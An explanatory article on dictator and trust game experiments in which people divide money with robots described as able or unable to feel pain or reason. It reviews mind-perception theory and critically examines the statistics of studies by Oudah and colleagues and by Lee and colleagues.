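# Altruism toward AI systems described as able to feel pain: what dictator games with bots show

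## The dictator game and how people judge minds

In the dictator game, one person, the giver, decides how to divide a sum of money with a second person, the recipient, who must accept the division. Economists and psychologists use it to measure how much people will give up for someone who can do nothing for them in return. A few research teams have replaced the human recipient with a bot, usually presented as a picture of a robot or a short text about a machine. Some also tell the giver that the bot can feel pain or emotion, or that it cannot, and then compare the amounts given. If people give more to a bot they believe can feel, they may be granting it some moral standing, meaning that they think its treatment matters for its own sake. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends on what the game measures and how people judge minds.

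### Three games with ten dollars

Suppose an experimenter gives Anna $10 and tells her that she may pass any part of it to Ben, whom she will never meet. Ben makes no decisions in the game, so he can neither repay her for sending money nor punish her for keeping it. If Anna cares only about her own money, she will send nothing. If she sends $3, something other than the pursuit of money must explain it.

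In the ultimatum game, Anna proposes how to split $10 with Ben, and if Ben rejects the offer, both get nothing. If Ben cared only about money, he would accept $1, and a selfish Anna who knew this would offer no more. But people do reject offers they find insulting. Suppose Anna thinks Ben has an even chance of refusing $1 and will certainly accept $4. Offering $1 then earns her $4.50 on average, while offering $4 earns her $6. She would therefore offer $4 even if she were selfish, so an observer cannot tell from the offer whether she is generous. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, by Larney, Rotella and Barclay, accordingly treats the ultimatum game as a model of bargaining and the dictator game as a model of charitable giving.

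In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever Anna sends, and Ben then chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. If Anna sends *x* dollars and Ben returns a share *r* of what he receives, she ends with 10 − *x* + 3*rx* dollars, so she expects to gain by sending money whenever she expects *r* to exceed one third. If she expects Ben to return half, she expects $1.50 back for each dollar she sends, and $15 in total if she sends all ten. A large transfer may therefore reflect only Anna's belief that Ben is reliable or, when Ben is a bot, her guess about his programming.

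Of the three games, only the dictator game removes these calculations. In *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026) say the game can therefore measure willingness to sacrifice for others, though they add that researchers still dispute whether the transfers reflect altruism or obedience to social norms.

### What people give to other people

The selfish prediction is often wrong when the recipient is human. According to Dev and colleagues, only about 40% of givers in the standard game keep the whole sum. They also cite two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments. Engel (2011) found an average transfer of 28.35% of the sum, and Doñate-Buendía and colleagues (2022) found 29.56%. On Anna's $10, that is $2.84 or $2.96.

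However, the average may not be typical of individual givers. If two in five people send nothing and the mean is still around 29%, the other three must send a little under half each, on average. This matters for experiments with bots because a description of the recipient could raise the mean either by persuading people who would have kept everything to give something, or by persuading people who would have given anyway to give more.

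The benchmark also varies with the form of the game and who plays it. In these meta-analyses, women give more than men, older adults more than younger ones, and non-students more than students. Givers are much more likely to keep everything when the money is real than when it is imaginary. Larger sums and repeated rounds also make people less generous. A team that finds a mean transfer of 20% to a robot and compares it with the 28% that people give to people may therefore be comparing students with non-students or imaginary money with real money. It is much more reliable to make the comparison within a single experiment, where the givers and the rules stay the same and only the description of the recipient changes.

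### Experience and agency

When researchers vary how they describe a bot, they most often draw on a psychological theory of how people perceive minds. The theory comes mainly from *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page paper in *Science*. In it, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people judge minds along a single scale, as psychologists had generally assumed, or along more than one.

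The researchers put 24 surveys online about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans at different stages or in different conditions: a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a girl of five, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet. Each survey had one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, and the respondent answered it on a five-point scale for all 78 pairs. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities, such as hunger, fear, joy, memory, planning and self-control. The other six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked better. The team analyzed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, who found the site through links and were on average 30 years old, mostly white and mostly women.

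The researchers derived the two dimensions from the ratings after collecting them. They computed each character's average rating for every capacity, then measured how strongly the capacities correlated across the thirteen characters. Characters rated high on hunger, for example, also tended to be rated high on fear. The researchers used principal components analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, and found that two components accounted for 97% of the variation. They called the first Experience, the capacity to feel, which included eleven capacities, such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy. They called the second Agency, the capacity to plan and act, which included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

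Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and Agency for 8%. The capacities did not divide cleanly between the two dimensions. The paper's supplement lists how closely each capacity follows each dimension, as a "loading" with a maximum of 1. Pain loads at 0.89 on Experience and 0.41 on Agency, so it belongs fairly clearly to Experience. Consciousness loads at 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency, so assigning it to Experience is nearly arbitrary.

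The survey introduced Kismet as a "sociable" robot that reads social signals and responds with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. According to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), respondents put its agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child. Despite the description, they rated its experience, or capacity to feel, at about the level of a dead person's.

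AI systems have changed a great deal since 2007, but this judgment has changed less than one might expect. Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate fourteen real AI systems and twelve other entities, using two questions about pain and pleasure to measure experience. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. A robot dog named Jennie scored highest of the AI systems, but still far below an ant. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, surveyed passers-by at fairs, shopping venues and a museum. On a seven-point scale, participants rated AI in general 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on average. After a fifteen-minute conversation with a companion chatbot, they rated that chatbot 2.29 for experience.

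These averages can hide a minority who see things differently. In a nationally representative survey by Anthis and colleagues, cited by Ladak and colleagues, 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT is sentient, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI is. People also attribute more emotional capacity to robots with a social role than to robots with an economic one, according to a review of earlier work in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025). Still, most people who are told in an experiment that a bot can feel pain do not believe it beforehand.

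### Moral agents and moral patients

Gray and colleagues linked the two dimensions, Agency and Experience, to morality through the six personal judgments. In one survey, respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the thirteen characters, their answers correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. In another, respondents chose which character they would find more painful to harm, and those answers correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency.

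The researchers connected this reversal to an old distinction in philosophy. A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who can bear responsibility for them. A moral patient is a being to whom others can do right or wrong. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* that a moral patient has legitimate interests that others should take into account, and that these limit how others may treat it. A healthy adult is both an agent and a patient. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent, since people think it is wrong to hurt a baby but don't blame it for what it breaks. According to mind perception theory, people hold a being responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, and they think it can be wronged to the extent that they see experience in it.

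The 2007 data fit the idea that perceived feeling makes people unwilling to hurt, but they have two limits when applied to money. First, they are correlations across only thirteen characters, which differ in many ways besides their apparent capacity to feel, so they cannot show that perceived feeling causes the reluctance to harm. Second, they do not show that perceived feeling alone makes people generous, a caution that later summaries tend to omit. The survey question closest to giving asked which of two characters the respondent would choose to make happy, and the answers correlated with both dimensions, as did answers about which character to save from destruction.

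### Where pain belongs

Later researchers have disputed how many dimensions people use to judge minds. This matters in practice to anyone who plans to tell people that a bot feels "pain" in one study and "emotion" in another.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) objected in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the 2007 survey had respondents compare many characters on one capacity at a time, which shows how people rank beings but not which capacities they think belong together. They instead asked each participant to rate a single being on forty capacities. In the first study the being was either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what each can do. If participants who said the robot could feel pain also tended to say it could feel hunger, that was evidence that people treat the two as related. Across four studies the capacities fell into the same three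 groups, which the team named body, heart and mind. Pain belonged to the body group, along with hunger and tiredness, with a loading between 0.86 and 0.92 in every study. Pride, guilt and embarrassment belonged to the heart group, and seeing and remembering to the mind group. Participants readily said that robots had some of the perceptual abilities in the mind group, such as sensing temperatures.

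The same team repeated the 2007 survey with its original method and again found the dimensions of experience and agency. The two results are therefore compatible, because the 2007 result describes how people compare beings, while the team's own result describes how people divide up mental life.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, found three dimensions by a different method, using a wider list of capacities and varying both the questions and the beings. The dimensions were Affect (which includes pain), Moral and Mental Regulation (which includes planning, empathy and values) and Reality Interaction (which includes perceiving, remembering and communicating). When Malle asked people which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, the capacities formed five groups, and pain and happiness were no longer in the same group.

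| Scheme | Dimensions | Pain | Joy or happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Experience, agency | Experience | Experience |
| Weisman and colleagues | Body, heart, mind | Body | Split between heart and body |
| Malle, capacities people attribute | Affect, moral and mental regulation, reality interaction | Affect | Affect |
| Malle, capacities people want in robots | Negative affect, positive social affect, moral cognition, social cognition, reality interaction | Negative affect | Positive social affect |

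The number of factors can change even when the list of capacities hardly does. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ratings of a robot on most of the 2007 capacities produced three factors in one experiment and two in another. There is probably no single correct number. Pain is among the clearest markers of experience in the original scheme. On the body, heart and mind account, however, describing a bot as able to feel pain gives it something like an animal's body, while describing it as able to feel guilt or pride gives it something closer to a person's social life. Givers in dictator games might respond to one description and not the other.

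### From perceived feeling to a transfer

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, combine the theory with the games. Kurt Gray, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, was on the team. Their argument starts from earlier findings that empathy influences altruism. Empathy goes with the ability to perceive what another being feels. A giver who sees no capacity for feeling in the recipient has nothing to empathize with, and so lacks one of the usual reasons to give. If a bot appears able to feel, the giver has that reason again and should transfer more in the dictator game.

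The recipient in a dictator game can only receive help, which puts it in the position of a moral patient. The recipient in a trust game decides whether to pay the giver back, which puts it in the position of a moral agent, so perceived agency should matter there if the argument is right. Testing both predictions is stricter than testing one. If any flattering description raised transfers in both games, people might just be giving more to a machine that seems more impressive. That explanation is less plausible if a description of feeling raises transfers in the dictator game and a description of planning and self-control raises them in the trust game.

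Describing a bot as able to feel pain may not lead people to give it more money. They may not believe the description, they may believe it but feel no empathy, or they may feel empathy but see no use in giving money to a machine. Researchers cannot tell from the amount given alone which of these happened or, if giving does rise, whether empathy was the cause.

Both the theory and the experiments concern perceived feeling. Oudah and colleagues told participants in their pain experiment that a robot was "capable" or "not capable" of feeling pain, and other teams used descriptions or displays of emotion. None of the experiments showed that a bot could feel anything.

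## The experiment that described robots as able to feel pain

Oudah and colleagues tested their two predictions in three online studies with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small sums for short tasks. In Study 1 they chose a series of robot faces. In Study 2 they compared how people rated each face with how much money people sent to it. In Study 3 they kept the faces fixed and changed a sentence about whether the robot could feel pain. Study 3 is the study that tests whether such a description changes giving, and they reported only that study when they summarized the work in a conference abstract later in 2024. Study 2's statistics are more impressive but easy to misread.

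### Choosing the faces

The team wanted faces that ranged from clearly mechanical to clearly human. They searched the web for photographs of real humanoid robots that writers had called "uncanny" and kept five that showed the whole face and both eyes. They then made a series from each photograph, using a deep learning system to make the face look gradually more human and a graphics editor to make it look more like a machine.

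"Uncanny" here refers to the uncanny valley, an idea from the robotics pioneer Mori. He proposed that people like robots more as robots look more human, until a robot looks almost but not quite human. Such a robot strikes people as eerie, and they like it much less. Liking recovers once a robot looks fully human, so the "valley" is the dip in a graph of liking against human-likeness.

In Study 1, 1,000 people, 200 for each of the five series, used sliders from −100 to +100 to rate how human-like and how pleasant each face was, among other things. (The team recruited 1,109 people but excluded those who failed an attention check.) The team wanted a series in which the faces became steadily more human-like and more pleasant, apart from one face near the middle that people found much less pleasant. One series failed because human-likeness did not rise steadily, and another because pleasantness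 had no dip. Of the remaining three, the team picked the one with the deepest dip, which came from a photograph of a humanoid robot called Saya.

The dip was useful for Study 2 because if every favorable impression of a robot rose together along the series, nobody could tell which one affected giving. In the Saya series, at least one face was more human-like but less pleasant than the face before it. But all the faces came from one robot, and people might respond to something particular about Saya. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons* uses ratings of faces to explain why researchers need to generalize beyond the particular pictures and people in their studies.

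### Money for six faces

The 730 participants in Study 2 had rated the Saya faces beforehand. Each played a dictator game with six robots, one for each face in the series, and a trust game with the same six. The team randomized the order of the games and the faces. It told participants that the robots ran programs for social interaction with humans and could make decisions. Before each game, participants had to answer three questions about the rules correctly. After both games, they rated every face for experience and agency.

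Participants were paid real money: $1.50 for taking part, up to $0.50 for understanding the rules at the first attempt, and a bonus that depended on their earnings in the games. They received $4.50 on average, so the bonus must have averaged at least $2.50. The article does not state how much a giver had to divide in each round or whether every round counted toward the bonus, so it is unclear how much real money a giver gave up with each transfer.

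Across the faces, average ratings of experience rose with human-likeness (a correlation of 0.99), while average ratings of agency followed pleasantness instead (0.90). Participants rated the uncanny face noticeably higher on experience than the face before it, but slightly lower on agency. *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, a separate study of how robots' appearance affects judgments of their minds, found a similar dip in agency at around 75% human-likeness, so the dip is probably not peculiar to Saya. In that study, however, ratings of experience leveled off at medium human-likeness instead of continuing to rise.

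In the dictator game, participants gave an average of more than 20% of the sum to the faces beyond the uncanny one. The team considered this comparable to what people give each other, though the averages in the two meta-analyses are closer to 29%. In the trust game, participants sent more than half of the sum to every face except the uncanny one.

The team then fitted a straight line to the ratings and transfers in each game. Rated experience accounted for 91% of the variation in dictator game transfers (p = 0.002), and rated agency accounted for 65% of the variation in trust game transfers (p = 0.030). Both percentages are adjusted R² values, which correct for how easily a line fits a small number of points. The p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least as strong as the observed one if there were really none.

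### Six points on a line

The regression behind the 91% appears to have only six data points, one for each face. We therefore can't conclude from it that knowing how much feeling a person sees in a robot would let us predict almost exactly how much that person will send it.

Oudah and colleagues say that they grouped the data by face when they computed the correlations with human-likeness and pleasantness. They do not say this about the regressions, but the published p-values are consistent with grouping there too. With six data points, an adjusted R² of 91% implies a p-value of 0.002, and 65% implies one of about 0.03. These are the published values or very close to them. With 730 data points, an adjusted R² of 65% would imply a p-value far below one in a billion.

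Each point therefore seems to show a face's average rating and average transfer across 730 people. Averaging removes the differences between people, which can make a weak relation look very strong. In the invented data below, four givers rate three faces for experience from 1 to 7 and then decide what share of a sum to send to each.

| | Face A | Face B | Face C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver 1 | rates 1, sends 0% | rates 2, sends 25% | rates 7, sends 10% |
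| Giver 2 | rates 1, sends 20% | rates 2, sends 5% | rates 7, sends 30% |
| Giver 3 | rates 5, sends 0% | rates 6, sends 25% | rates 3, sends 10% |
| Giver 4 | rates 5, sends 20% | rates 6, sends 5% | rates 3, sends 30% |
| Average | 3, 10% | 4, 15% | 5, 20% |

The averages lie exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 100%, and each extra point of rated experience goes with another 5% of the sum. But across the twelve individual decisions, the correlation between rating and transfer is only 0.14, so the ratings account for just 2% of the variation. The two people who rate Face A at 5 send no more than the two who rate it at 1, and the same is true of the other faces. Giver 4 sends the most to the face they think least able to feel. The averages line up because Face C gets somewhat higher ratings and larger transfers than Face A, while the much bigger differences between people cancel out.

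The same thing happens in real data. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among individuals with correlations among regional averages. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals but 0.946 across nine geographic divisions. Averaging can even reverse a relation. Foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (−0.619), because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was high. Statisticians now use "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of treating a relation between groups as a relation between individuals.

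The same problem arises in research on how people judge others. *Staying Streetwise*, in which participants rated how intimidating nine targets on a screen seemed, warns that correlating each target's average rating "falsely increases the size of correlations". The study also computed a correlation for each participant and averaged the results. In the invented data, the four givers' correlations are 0.04, 0.70, 0.43 and −0.95, which average only 0.06. This analysis would suit Study 2 because every participant rated and paid all six faces. A multilevel model, like the one in *Matching novel face and voice identity using static and dynamic facial images*, would also work. It keeps every individual decision in the data and treats the participants and the pictures as samples from larger populations.

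The 91% is still informative. Six points rarely fall so close to a line by chance, and a designer who wants to know which of these faces would attract the most money should look at averages. But the argument from empathy is that an individual gives a robot more because she sees that it can feel. The averages for six faces could show this relation whether that effect is strong, weak or absent.

### Attractiveness and other differences between the faces

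Even at the level of faces, the relation between experience ratings and transfers might have nothing to do with feeling. Oudah and colleagues raise the possibility that the faces differ in attractiveness. Suppose the most human-like face is also the most attractive and the uncanny face is the least attractive. People might give more to attractive faces and also credit them with richer inner lives. Ratings of experience would then rise and fall with transfers even if no giver wondered whether the robot could feel.

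Human-likeness is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. People may simply give more to things that look like people. Human-likeness correlated at 0.99 with rated experience across the faces, so if the regression used the same six averages, it must account for more than 80% of the variation in dictator game transfers. The possible range is wider for the trust game, where pleasantness could account for anything from under a third of the variation to nearly all of it.

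The uncanny face best separates these explanations within the series, because rated experience rose there while rated agency fell slightly. If perceived feeling drives giving, dictator game transfers should have risen at that face. Instead, the paper reports that transfers dropped there in both games, though more in the trust game. One face cannot refute the hypothesis, but it is awkward that the prediction does worst where the data are most informative, and the 91% figure alone does not show this.

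Another problem is that participants rated experience and agency after they had sent money to the faces. Someone who has just given a robot part of a bonus may credit it with feelings to justify the gift. In that case, the giving would have influenced the ratings.

The authors report only one result about individuals, the correlation between what each person sent in the dictator game and what the same person sent in the trust game. They calculated it separately for each face, and it never exceeded 0.26. This is some evidence that the two games measure different things, as the theory requires, but it has no bearing on whether either amount depends on perceived feeling.

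### The sentence about pain

The team ran Study 3 to address these confounds, recruiting 150 new participants in March 2024. This was more than two years after Study 2 and about eleven weeks before the article appeared, so the study was probably a late addition, perhaps requested by reviewers. Participants again played both games with robots, but now they read a description of each robot's abilities. The description of experience was "This robot is capable of feeling pain" or "This robot is not capable of feeling pain." The description of agency was "This robot is capable of planning actions and exercising self-control", or the same sentence with "not capable".

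The two sentences combine into four descriptions. The team repeated the experiment with two of the Saya faces, the second and second-to-last in the series, so that the result would not depend on a single picture. Only one participant had seen any of the pictures before.

The sentence about pain might have made givers uneasy and lowered transfers rather than raised them. Gray and Wegner (2012) had argued in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that human-looking robots unsettle people because they seem able to feel, an ability that people think machines fundamentally lack.

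The results instead followed the team's predictions. The table shows the reported pattern, with "higher" and "lower" describing transfers within the same game.

| Description of the robot | Dictator game | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Can feel pain, can plan | Higher | Higher |
| Can feel pain, cannot plan | Higher | Lower |
| Cannot feel pain, can plan | Lower | Higher |
| Cannot feel pain, cannot plan | Lower | Lower |

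In the dictator game, participants gave more to robots described as able to feel pain, whether or not those robots could supposedly also plan. In the trust game, they sent more to robots described as able to plan, regardless of any supposed ability to feel pain. The team compared conditions with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the transfers by size and checks whether some conditions have higher ranks than chance would explain. Transfers differed among the four descriptions in both games (p < 0.001), but not detectably between the two faces (p = 0.76 in the dictator game and 0.37 in the trust game).

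### From the sentence to the perception

This experiment is much better evidence of causation than Study 2. The team chose which description accompanied which robot, and the same face appeared with both versions of each sentence, so attractiveness cannot explain why people gave more money with one version. If the team assigned the descriptions at random, the difference must come from the wording or chance, and a p-value below 0.001 makes chance an unlikely explanation.

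The paper goes further and concludes that the *perception* of experience influences altruism. That conclusion requires evidence that the sentence changed what participants thought the robot could feel. A manipulation check, such as asking participants afterward how much pain the robot could feel, would help to establish this, but the paper reports none for Study 3. Some participants may have believed the sentence about pain, while others may have treated it as a story and played along. A few may have inferred that the experimenters wanted them to be kind. Each of these reactions could raise transfers, but only the first involves a belief that the robot can feel.

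The two sentences may also differ in how believable they are. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* points out that people expect machines to compute, plan and carry out tasks, so a claim that a machine has agency rarely conflicts with their idea of a machine, but a claim that it can feel does. "Capable of feeling pain" therefore contradicts what participants already assumed, which is that the robot is "not capable of feeling pain". For planning, the denial may be more surprising. If Study 3 kept the introduction from Study 2, participants read that the robot could make decisions and then, in half of the descriptions, that it could not plan its actions.

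The article mentions no condition in which people read nothing about the robot's feelings, so it is unclear which description changed how much they gave. Suppose people send 15% of the sum to a robot without any such description. If they send 20% to a robot described as able to feel pain and 15% to one described as unable to, the description of pain made them more generous. If they send 15% and 10%, the description of pain had no effect, and the denial of feeling gave them an excuse to keep more. The gap is five percentage points in both cases, but only the first fits the usual summary that people give more to a robot described as able to feel.

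### How much weight Study 3 can bear

The article shows the amounts people sent in a plot, but its text gives only p-values, with no average transfers or effect sizes. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so a value below 0.001 could come from a large difference or from a modest but very consistent one. The size matters a good deal for the question of moral concern, because finding that a description doubles what people give a robot would mean something different from finding that it adds a few cents.

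The article also doesn't state how many of the descriptions each participant saw. If each person saw only one, about 37 people saw each description, which is a small group for a measure as variable as dictator game transfers. If each person saw all four, as participants in Study 2 saw all six faces, the comparison is more precise, but participants could see the wording change between "capable" and "not capable" from one robot to the next, which would make the experiment's purpose easy to guess. The second design seems more likely, because the article describes Study 3 as similar to Study 2 apart from the descriptions, and participants took almost 17 minutes, slightly longer than people needed for the twelve games and the ratings in Study 2.

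If each person did make several decisions, the Kruskal-Wallis test was not ideal, since it assumes that observations are independent. Two decisions by the same person are usually similar, because generous people tend to be generous each time. Ignoring that similarity generally makes it harder to detect the effect of a description that varies within each person. The mistake would therefore be more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one, so the main finding probably still holds.

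After the overall test, the team compared the descriptions in pairs and marked differences on the graph with one star for a p-value below 0.1, two for one below 0.05, and three for one below 0.01. Psychologists more commonly give the first star at 0.05, so readers used to that convention would mistake a one-star difference for one that is significant by that standard. The four descriptions make six pairs, so if the descriptions made no difference and the team did not correct for the number of comparisons, at least one pair would get a star roughly a third of the time. This problem could affect any single-star comparison, but not the overall p-values below 0.001.

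Oudah and colleagues mention no preregistration for Study 3, the only one of the three studies that supports a causal claim. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so that they cannot pick the most flattering analysis after seeing the results. Oudah and colleagues preregistered Studies 1 and 2 before analyzing the outcomes, a looser commitment than preregistering before collecting any data. They had a clear prediction before running Study 3, because the preregistration for Study 2 already concerned the influence of mind perception on altruism and trust. But without a preregistration for Study 3, a reader cannot check whether they also fixed the number of participants, the choice of faces and the statistical tests in advance.

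Participant quality is a smaller worry. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, which examined the platform in 2024, the year of Study 3, found low-quality responses such as "straightlining", or giving the same answer to one question after another. Oudah and colleagues recruited only workers whom a screening service had approved for their attention in earlier tasks. People who answer without reading would mostly make the difference between the descriptions harder to detect, because the text would not affect how much they send.

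The claim about the pictures is the weakest in the article. Because the two faces made no detectable difference in Study 3, the team concludes that the descriptions "nullify" the effect of appearance found in Study 2. But Study 3 could have missed a real difference, especially with 150 people instead of 730. If 75 people saw each face and individual transfers had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 20% of the sum, the team could estimate the gap between the faces only to within about six percentage points in either direction. A real gap of four or five points could easily go unnoticed. The team also used only two faces and left out both ends of the series, where the contrast in appearance is greatest.

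To test whether text cancels the effect of appearance, researchers would have to show the same faces with and without descriptions in one experiment and check whether the gap between the faces shrinks with the text. It may well shrink, because a written statement that a robot feels pain is more direct information than the shape of its face, and people might reasonably rely on it. But this is still a plausible guess based on comparing two studies with different participants, more than two years apart.

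### The specificity of mind hypothesis

Oudah and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the three studies that they call the "specificity of mind" hypothesis. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010), Gray, Wegner and two other psychologists had already asked how perceiving a mind in something affects people's behavior. The new hypothesis is that the effect depends on which part of a mind people perceive. It predicts that people will be kinder to a being they think can feel, and more willing to rely on one they think can plan and control itself.

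In Study 3, each sentence affected transfers in one game and apparently not in the other. This counts against the view that mind perception is a single quantity, where any sign of a mind makes a robot seem more like a person and leads people to treat it better in every respect. If that were true, both sentences should have raised transfers in both games. The results also count against the idea that participants were simply rewarding the more impressive machine, since a robot described as able to plan did not receive more in the dictator game.

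It is uncertain whether the description's effect differed between the games, because the reported comparisons are within each game, not between them. Suppose the sentence about pain raised transfers by eight percentage points in the dictator game and by five in the trust game, with a margin of error of six points on each estimate. Only the first effect would be statistically significant, but the difference between them would be three points with a margin of error of more than eight. That would not be evidence that the sentence worked differently in the two games. The hypothesis is about this difference, so it needs a test for an interaction effect, which would show whether the effect of the description depends on the game.

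The trust half of the hypothesis may also have a simpler explanation, because even a selfish giver in the trust game cares whether the robot will repay. A robot that cannot plan or control itself might return nothing or a random amount, while its capacity for pain has no obvious effect on repayment. Self-interest would therefore produce the trust game results even if nobody saw the robot as a moral agent.

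The dictator game results are harder to explain in this way, because the giver gets nothing back. They are also the results that bear on moral concern. But giving money to a robot is an odd way to help it. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, which also used a dictator game with a robot, acknowledges the objection that a robot has no obvious use for money. Oudah and colleagues do not state in the article what participants knew about what would happen to the robot's earnings, and that knowledge could affect how much they gave. A robot that feels pain might seem to have needs that money could meet. If so, the sentence about pain would have raised transfers partly by making the gift seem less pointless.

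The hypothesis also covers experience in general, while Study 3 varied only pain. Oudah and colleagues advise designers who want people to treat a machine altruistically to emphasize its capacity to feel, for example by giving it facial expressions. Their experiment did not vary facial expressions, and its two faces made no detectable difference to giving. In the body, heart and mind scheme, pain belongs to the body, while a smiling or worried face is closer to the heart. A description of emotion might therefore affect giving differently. Lee and colleagues have also reported a conflicting result on perceived minds and giving.

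## Other experiments on perceived feelings and giving

Oudah and colleagues' participants gave more to a robot that could supposedly feel pain, whether or not it could also plan. *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges* (Lee, Lucas and Gratch, 2021) had earlier reported a different pattern in a similar experiment about emotion. If the machine could not reason, participants gave it twice as much when it could feel as when it could not. If the machine could reason, the ability to feel made no detectable difference. The disagreement matters because people who come to see an AI system as able to feel will probably also see it as able to reason.

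### Twenty lottery tickets

Lee and colleagues recruited 202 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them 20 tickets for a $10 lottery, to divide with a machine. Each participant first read one of four descriptions of the machine. It either felt emotions and reacted to other people's emotions, or did neither. It also either had "state-of-the-art" AI, sophisticated logical thinking and the ability to reason about how its actions and emotional expressions affect people's emotions, or had simple AI without these abilities. The team treated reasoning about people's emotions as part of agency, in line with Gray and colleagues' survey, where emotion recognition belonged to agency and having emotions belonged to experience.

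The table shows the average transfers in tickets.

| | Cannot feel | Can feel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot reason | 3.96 | 7.90 | +3.94 |
| Can reason | 6.62 | 6.06 | −0.56 |

The description of feeling raised the average transfer from 20% to 40% of the tickets for the machine that could not reason, while the average for the machine that could reason fell from 33% to 30%.

The stakes were real but very small. If all the participants' tickets went into one draw, there were 4,040 tickets for a single $10 prize, so each ticket was worth about a quarter of a cent and all 20 were worth about five cents. Participants could not have worked this out, because they knew only that more tickets meant a better chance of winning.

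### How precise the averages are

Each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.90 tickets, which is roughly how far it would typically differ from the true average because of who happened to take part. The standard error of the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(0.90² + 0.90²), or 1.27 tickets. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of an estimate.

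When the machine could not reason, describing it as able to feel raised transfers by 3.94 tickets, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.5, so even the low end is an increase. When it could reason, the interval runs from a loss of 3.1 tickets (15% of the sum) to a gain of almost 2 (nearly 10%), so the description could have lowered transfers or raised them. The experiment was too small to show that feeling makes no difference once a machine can reason.

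The interaction effect is the gap between the two differences, 3.94 − (−0.56) = 4.50 tickets. It depends on all four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.90²) = 1.80. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives 2.5, and squaring that gives an F statistic of 6.25, which matches the published 6.26 apart from rounding. If the effect of feeling did not depend on reasoning, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 80 experiments (p = 0.013).

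The overall effect of feeling is the average of the two differences, which is 1.69 tickets with a standard error of 0.90. The ratio of the effect to its standard error is 1.88 and its square is 3.53, which gives p = 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Averaging a large increase with a slight decrease cut the estimated effect by more than half but the standard error by less than a third. The paper's abstract includes the unqualified claim that agents with emotional capacity received more in the dictator game, but the table supports this only for machines that could not reason.

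Another possible reading of the table is that people gave less to a machine with no mind at all, and that the ability to either feel or reason was enough to bring giving up to the ordinary level. The machine that could do neither received about 4 tickets. The other three received between 6 and 8, and the differences among them are small enough to be chance. A single comparison between the mindless machine and the other three accounts for 78% of the variation among the four averages, while the interaction accounts for 63% and the overall effect of feeling for 35%.

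In Lee and colleagues' data, a machine that could not feel received 2.66 more tickets if it could reason. Taken by itself, that difference is about at the threshold for statistical significance. If the ability to reason did increase giving, that would count as evidence against the specificity of mind hypothesis, under which reasoning should not affect how much a recipient gets in a dictator game. The comparison was chosen after seeing the results, however, which calls for caution.

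### What participants thought of the machine

Unlike Oudah and colleagues in their pain experiment, Lee and colleagues reported a manipulation check. After the games, participants rated the machine from 1 to 7 on seventeen capacities. Ten of these were capacities for experience, including fear, hunger, joy, pride, and "physical or emotional pain".

The description of feeling raised the average rating of experience from 2.15 to 3.35 (p < 0.001), which is still below the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants in the "can feel" groups, who read that the machine felt emotions, still tended to disagree that it appeared capable of having them. The scale may explain some of this skepticism, since someone could accept that a machine feels joy but deny that it gets hungry.

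Each description also raised ratings of the other dimension. The description of feeling raised ratings of agency from 3.03 to 3.94, about three quarters as much as it raised ratings of experience. The description of reasoning raised ratings of agency from 2.88 to 4.09 and of experience from 2.47 to 3.03. The wording may be partly responsible, because a machine that "reacts to the emotions expressed by others" must first recognize them, and the team counted recognition as agency. An increase in giving after the description of feeling could therefore come from perceived experience or perceived agency.

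The check also raises a problem for the idea that perceived feeling drives giving. The description of feeling raised ratings of experience by a similar amount whether or not the machine could reason (interaction p = 0.45). If transfers simply followed perceived experience, they should have risen in both cases, but they rose in only one. The ratings are noisy, and participants made them after playing two games, so this mismatch challenges the theory but hardly refutes it.

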